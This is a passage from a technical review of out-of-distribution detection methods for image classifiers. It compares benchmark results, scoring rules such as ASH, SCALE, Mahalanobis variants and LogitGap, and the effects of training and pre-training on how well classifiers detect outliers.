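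Mao and colleagues trace the failures to ID images that the classifier labels wrongly and with low confidence. These made up 93.2% of the misclassified images, and their energy scores overlapped with those of the outliers. With the DivideMix method, the AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from outliers was about 71% after training on clean labels and about 50% after training on noisy ones. The number of misclassified images had gone down, so the problem was the scores of those that remained.

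Individual figures from this benchmark need caution because each comes from a single training run. The far-OOD group also includes the resized LSUN images with artificial noise. Five of the six methods have exactly the same AUROC on two versions of CIFAR-10 with different human labelling errors, although their accuracies differ, which looks like a reporting error. None of these problems would easily produce gaps of 20 or 30 points between methods of similar accuracy, but they make smaller differences unreliable.

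### What a single-model leaderboard can tell a user

These studies agree most clearly that ReAct and ASH, which reshape activations, do very well on the original ResNet-50 but lose much of their advantage on transformers. Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern in a small check with four ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K, where detectors based on distances or feature statistics held up better.

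The evidence on distance-based detectors is mixed. Krumpl and colleagues name nearest neighbours among the steadier choices for networks with modern training, but on NINCO nearest neighbours beat MSP on only 10 of 26 networks. These findings can both be true because a detector can give similar results on every training recipe without being the best on any, and because the Krumpl average includes digits and synthetic patterns as well as hard photographs. On hard photographs, relative Mahalanobis and the cosine detectors have a better record across networks than nearest neighbours.

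OpenOOD's main ImageNet table is therefore most useful to someone who runs the same ResNet-50 with the same weights. Krumpl and colleagues likewise expect top-ranked detectors to remain reliable on networks with standard training. For a different network, the pairing effect is too large to assume that the top-ranked detector will still rank first, so the table is better used as a list of candidates to try, together with MSP and a few detectors that did well on other architectures.

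Such a trial takes little work, because post-hoc detectors need no retraining and OpenOOD's evaluator accepts other networks. It helps to run the code on the leaderboard's own ResNet-50 first. If it doesn't reproduce the published score, the implementation may be at fault, as it probably was for Gram, and a poor result on the new network would be weak evidence against the detector.

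## How much better are current detectors than the 2017 baseline?

Even a leaderboard built on one network can show how much detectors have improved on MSP when the images and classifier are the same. With OpenOOD 1.5's ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, MSP has an AUROC of 76.02% on near-OOD images and 85.23% on far-OOD images. ASH, the best post-hoc detector on that leaderboard, reaches 78.17% and 95.74%. Training the classifier with AugMix raises ASH to 82.16% and 96.05%.

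Subtracting a detector's AUROC from 100% gives the share of ID-OOD pairs it ranks wrongly. On the ordinary network, ASH ranks 71% fewer pairs wrongly than MSP on far-OOD images, but only 9% fewer on near-OOD ones. With AugMix, the near-OOD reduction is 26%. ID contamination in SSB-hard hides part of the near-OOD progress, because it may limit even a perfect detector to an average AUROC of about 90%.

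The table compares MSP with some of the strongest results that Zhang and colleagues report for methods that use no outlier data. It gives AUROC in percent, with the gain over MSP in brackets.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, stronger method | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, stronger method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | Rotation prediction, 92.7 (+4.7) | 90.7 | LogitNorm, 96.7 (+6.0) |
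| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | Maximum logit, 81.1 (+0.8) | 77.8 | Generalized ODIN, 85.7 (+7.9) |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | MSP with RegMixup training, 84.1 (+0.8) | 90.1 | ASH with PixMix training, 95.0 (+4.9) |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | ASH with AugMix training, 82.2 (+6.1) | 85.2 | ASH with AugMix training, 96.1 (+10.8) |

LogitNorm holds the length of the logit vector fixed during training, so the network can't lower its loss just by making all its logits larger. PixMix is a data augmentation method.

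No single user would get all these gains, because the eight results come from seven different combinations of training and scoring.

Some of the gains also come with lower classification accuracy or longer running times. Generalized ODIN lowers the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that MSP, maximum logit and ReAct add little to the classifier's running time. ASH, nearest neighbours and rotation prediction can increase it by orders of magnitude.

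### Scoring rules since OpenOOD 1.5

SCALE is a small change to ASH. It multiplies the features by the same factor but doesn't set any of them to zero:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = e^{s_1/s_2}\, h(x)$$

This multiplies all of an image's logits by the same number, apart from the constant term $b$, so it rarely changes the predicted class. It fits the earlier finding that most of ASH's gain comes from rescaling.

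Hassan and colleagues compared SCALE with older detectors while testing their own method, Catalyst. They used four ImageNet classifiers and reran the older methods on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, the two that the original papers had not covered. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent over the four older ImageNet outlier sets.

| Network | MSP | ASH | SCALE | Catalyst with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
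| ResNet-34 | 68.8 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 64.8 | 22.8 | 21.9 | 17.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 70.5 | 38.7 | 34.3 | 30.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.5 | 30.3 | 28.1 | 25.4 |

SCALE beats ASH on all four, but ASH had already made most of the improvement over MSP. On the ResNet-50, SCALE's AUROC is 12.5 points above MSP's and 0.2 above ASH's. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, SCALE is clearly worse than ASH, with an FPR95 of 19.9% against 11.7%. But other researchers have reproduced SCALE's strong performance on ImageNet, where it had the best average rank in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 56 ResNet-50s.

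Catalyst uses information that the classifier normally averages away. In a ResNet, each feature is the mean of a small grid of activations. Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of every grid, caps it at a ceiling $c$, and multiplies an existing score by the sum:

$$S_{\text{Catalyst}}(x) = S(x)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\big(g_i(x),\, c\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the chosen statistic for grid $i$, and $n$ is the number of grids. A small bright patch raises a grid's maximum much more than its mean, so the maximum can add information that the feature vector lacks.

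The results in the table use the mean, and they beat SCALE on every network. Hassan and colleagues report a 22.25% reduction on ResNet-50, which is the relative drop from 21.9% to 17.0%, or 4.9 points. AUROC rises by 0.9 points. These are the developers' own figures on partly contaminated outlier sets. The developers found only a marginal gain over SCALE with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the outliers.

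Two other recent rules extend the Mahalanobis detector. Mahalanobis++, from Müller and Hein (2025), scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distances. If two images have feature vectors (2, 2) and (6, 6), the plain detector can place them at very different distances from the class mean, even though the vectors point in the same direction. Scaling makes the vectors identical, so their original lengths no longer affect the distances.

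MahaVar, from Kim and Yoon (2026), also treats a high variance of the squared distances to the different classes as evidence that an image is in-distribution. A constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance, as in the score that Lee and Kang used to test tuning on validation outliers. Suppose one image has squared distances of 20, 60 and 70 to three classes, and another has squared distances of 20, 25 and 30. Mahalanobis++ gives them the same score because the nearest class is equally far away. The variances are 467 and 17, so MahaVar ranks the first image as more in-distribution. This ranking makes sense if in-distribution images sit near one class and far from the rest, while outliers tend to lie between classes.

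Lee and Kang point out a practical weakness in the constant $\alpha$. If another implementation scales the features so that lengths double, the squared distances grow fourfold and their variance sixteenfold. The same $\alpha$ then gives the variance four times as much weight relative to the distance, which can change the ranking. A published value of $\alpha$ is therefore reliable only with the same scaling.

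Lee and Kang wrote their own versions of the detectors, and their VarRatio, which has no constant, beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks. This result independently supports using the variance. The constant seems to matter little, because the score with a tuned $\alpha$ averaged within 0.3 points of VarRatio on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. These comparisons rank detectors within the Mahalanobis family, but they don't measure how much their performance differs from that of MSP.

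LogitGap, from Liang and colleagues, is a recent rule that uses only the logits. If $f_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest logit, the score is

$$S_{\text{gap}}(x) = f_{(1)}(x) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} f_{(j)}(x).$$

By default, $N$ is 20% of the number of classes, because the lowest logits behave much the same for ID images and outliers. A second version chooses $N$ using at most 100 ID images and artificial outliers made by blending their features and adding noise.

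Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap accepts no more outliers than MSP does when the softmax temperature $T$ is above $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ImageNet that means a temperature of at least 1,998. When $T$ is that large,

$$\max_i \frac{e^{f_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{(1)} - \bar{f}}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average logit. This approximation ranks images exactly as LogitGap does with all classes included, so the proof gives little reason to expect a gain over MSP at ordinary temperatures. The experiments are better evidence. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, LogitGap raised the average AUROC over six outlier sets from 89.8% to 90.6%. With CLIP on ImageNet, it raised the average over three sets from 77.2% to 79.4%.

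Newer rules have thus made large differences on the older outlier sets and small ones on many harder tests.

### What classifier training adds

The ImageNet-1K results show the separate effects of training and scoring. On near-OOD images, replacing MSP with ASH adds 2.2 points, and replacing ordinary training with AugMix adds 1.5 points to MSP. Making both changes adds 6.1 points, 2.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. AugMix also adds 2.6 points to ReAct, more than it adds to MSP.

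Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images teach a network to rely less on superficial patterns, such as fine noise that happens to correlate with a class. Outliers that share these patterns would then activate the network less. They didn't test this explanation, and their other results limit how widely it applies. On ImageNet-200, AugMix added only 0.2 points to MSP and 0.5 to ASH, and ASH with AugMix remained below MSP with ordinary training. On ImageNet-1K, the five other augmentation methods all lowered ASH's far-OOD score. The 2.5-point bonus comes from one network per training recipe, so its size might change with another training run.

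Methods that redesign the training task did best on small images. On CIFAR-10, rotation prediction beat the strongest post-hoc detector by 2.0 points on near-OOD images. It scored 3.8 points below MSP on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 below on ImageNet-200, but 0.5 above on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-1K, LogitNorm gained 6.3 points on far-OOD images but lost 1.4 on near-OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues think these methods may need larger networks or longer training. Their ImageNet results may also understate what some of the methods can do, because they tested those methods only by fine-tuning an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

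### What larger pre-training adds

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan drew attention to pre-training in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), one of several studies that found vision transformers exceptionally good at detecting outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues confirmed this on NINCO. Their results for two versions of a ViT, shown in the table as AUROC percentages, indicate how much each source contributed.

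| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet-1K only | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 87.2 | 95.0 |

The better rule alone adds 5.1 points and pre-training alone adds 5.8. Together they add 13.6, more than any change of scoring rule or training recipe achieved on near-OOD images in OpenOOD. The 13.6-point gain comes from the best of nearly 300 combinations of network and detector, so a typical gain is smaller.

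The relative Mahalanobis distance gives a better idea of a typical gain. Its AUROC beat MSP's on all 26 networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested. The average lead was 5.9 points on the nine networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and 5.7 on the twelve trained only on ImageNet-1K. Pre-training therefore improved both detectors by similar amounts. In OpenOOD, however, the relative Mahalanobis distance is slightly behind MSP on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

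Models trained on other kinds of data have a mixed record. DINOv2 beat an ordinary classifier in all of OpenOOD's tests, while CLIP without further training helped mainly on far-OOD images. On NINCO, the largest CLIP model tested without ImageNet training reached an AUROC of 81.1% at best, slightly below the 81.5% that MSP gets with a ResNet-50. Two CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 89.2% and 90.0% with relative cosine, but only 78.8% and 81.1% with MSP. CLIP's features evidently help with hard outliers, but only after ID training and with a suitable detector.

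Many later methods adapt CLIP using a few ID images. CoOp learns the wording of the text prompts that CLIP compares with each image. ID-Like also learns prompts for artificial outliers that it makes from ID images. The table shows AUROC results from Liang and colleagues, who tested these methods on two outlier sets using the same CLIP model. GL-MCM is a version of CLIP's MSP that also scores parts of the image.

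| Detector | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's equivalent of MSP | 73.6 | 78.3 |
| Energy | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Maximum logit | 74.4 | 78.7 |
| GL-MCM | 76.0 | 77.3 |
| LogitGap, $N$ chosen automatically | 76.5 | 80.3 |
| CoOp, one image per class | 68.8 | 76.9 |
| ID-Like, one image per class | 75.8 | 68.6 |

CoOp is worse than the untuned baseline on both sets, and ID-Like is better on one and much worse on the other. Giving ID-Like more data, four images per class, lowered its AUROC to 71.8% on NINCO and 62.4% on ImageNet-OOD. For this model, a simple change to the scoring rule was a safer way to improve detection than tuning.

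### Had the networks already learned the new classes?

In 2022, Hendrycks and colleagues questioned CIFAR tests because many CIFAR-100 classes also appear in ImageNet-21K. A network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K may therefore have already learned to recognise objects that serve as outliers for CIFAR-10, even though their classes are not part of the classifier's task.

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for this effect on NINCO. Using a ViT that recognises the ImageNet-21K classes, they found that 55 of the 64 outlier classes overlap with that dataset. If pre-training helps mainly because it includes the outlier classes, it should reduce errors more on those 55 than on the other nine. The table shows how much pre-training reduced FPR95 in each group, in percentage points, for four architectures. A negative number means the detector got worse.

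| Network | MSP, 55 classes | MSP, 9 classes | Mahalanobis, 55 classes | Mahalanobis, 9 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 18.3 | 13.5 | 33.8 | 24.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| Swin V2-B | 20.9 | 6.1 | −1.8 | 18.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 14.6 | 14.1 | −1.1 | 3.5 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the groups overall, but the two detectors differed. MSP improved more on the overlapping classes with every network, as one would expect if earlier training on those classes helped. Mahalanobis improved more on the other nine classes with every network except the ViT. Two versions of DeiT III, another transformer, show both patterns.

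The best combination is the ViT with Mahalanobis. Earlier exposure could explain some of its gain on the 55 classes, but can't easily explain its 24.9-point gain on the nine. The 24.9-point estimate is rough because it rests on only nine classes, and error rates differ widely between NINCO's classes.

The two groups of outlier classes also differ in ways unrelated to ImageNet-21K. With a cosine detector, the largest CLIP model, which did not train on ImageNet-21K labels, accepted as in-distribution about 56% of outliers from the nine classes and about 75% from the others. The nine classes are easier for it, so comparing the groups' raw error rates would be misleading.

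With DINOv3, which learned its features without labels, the best detector still led MSP by 5.7 points on the outliers from ImageNet's own validation set. A clear gain therefore doesn't require labelled examples of the outlier classes, though DINOv3's training data may have included unlabelled pictures of the same objects.

The same question applies to vision-language models, because their training captions can name almost anything. Some newer detectors for CLIP also compare an image with a large vocabulary of extra concepts, or use a language model to suggest other categories. If the vocabulary includes "donut", the detector has a label for donuts that the ImageNet classifier lacks.

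For many users this is an advantage. A shop that wants its bread classifier to reject donuts has no reason to prefer a network trained without donut images. But a high score on donuts is weak evidence that the same system would detect an object missing from its pre-training data, such as a newly designed machine part. To test that, researchers need to control the pre-training data as well as the ID classes.

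### Almost no gain on ImageNet-OOD, a clear gain on NINCO

Results on two of the cleanest outlier sets seem to support opposite conclusions about progress. On ImageNet-OOD, the best detector that Yang and colleagues tested beat MSP by less than one point on average. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis detector beat MSP by almost eight points with a pre-trained ViT. The next table compares the gains over MSP in AUROC points. The ImageNet-OOD column averages 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

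| Detector | ImageNet-OOD, 13 networks | NINCO, ResNet-50 | NINCO, ViT on ImageNet-1K only | NINCO, pre-trained ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.8 | +5.3 |
| Energy | +0.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +5.5 |
| ViM | 0.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 | +6.8 |
| ReAct | −16.4 | −16.9 | +3.2 | +5.3 |
| Mahalanobis | −15.0 | −5.7 | +5.1 | +7.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | −20.5 | −5.2 | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | not tested | +3.5 | +5.9 | +6.8 |

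Most of the conflict disappears when the networks are similar. With a ResNet-50 on NINCO, maximum logit, energy and ViM perform about as well as MSP, and ReAct performs far worse, as on ImageNet-OOD. With a ViT instead, these methods outperform MSP on the same NINCO images. Some of the gains appear even when the ViT is trained only on ImageNet-1K, and pre-training increases them.

The choice of detectors explains another part. Yang and colleagues did not test relative Mahalanobis, which gained an average of 5.3 points on NINCO even with the six convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. It might also have gained on ImageNet-OOD, though perhaps less, because the 13 networks tested there came from torchvision. With OpenOOD's torchvision ResNet-50, the detector beats MSP by only 1.0 point on near-OOD images.

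Outlier classes probably matter less for simple scores. More than half of NINCO's classes are plants and animals, which ImageNet-OOD almost entirely excludes. Yet in the CLIP results above, energy scores 1.6 points below the MSP equivalent on both sets, while LogitGap scores above that equivalent by 2.9 points on NINCO and 1.9 on ImageNet-OOD. This consistency can't be assumed for other detectors, since ID-Like gained 2.2 points on one set and lost 9.8 on the other with the same underlying model. None of these CLIP tests included a Mahalanobis detector.

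The choice of metric affects the size of the gap between a detector and the baseline, and sometimes which one is ahead. With the pre-trained ViT, Mahalanobis beats MSP under both metrics, by 7.8 points in AUROC and 24 points in FPR95, so the improvement looks larger in NINCO's main results than it would in an AUROC table. Among the nine networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis beats MSP on all nine by AUROC but on only six by FPR95. Maximum logit beats MSP on five by AUROC and on all nine by FPR95.

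The networks and the choice of detectors are therefore probably the main explanation. Results on outliers from ImageNet's own validation set also support this. On the same images, the best detector beat MSP by 2.4 points with a ResNet-50 and by 9.8 points with EVA-02.

A controlled experiment is still missing that compares MSP with the Mahalanobis detectors on both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, using three copies of one ViT architecture. The first copy would train on ImageNet-1K alone, and the second would first pre-train on ImageNet-21K. The third would do the same pre-training without either benchmark's outlier classes, which matters especially for ImageNet-OOD because all 637 of its classes come from ImageNet-21K. If the Mahalanobis detectors kept most of their advantage over MSP from the second copy to the third, earlier exposure to the outlier classes could not be the main reason for that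 advantage.
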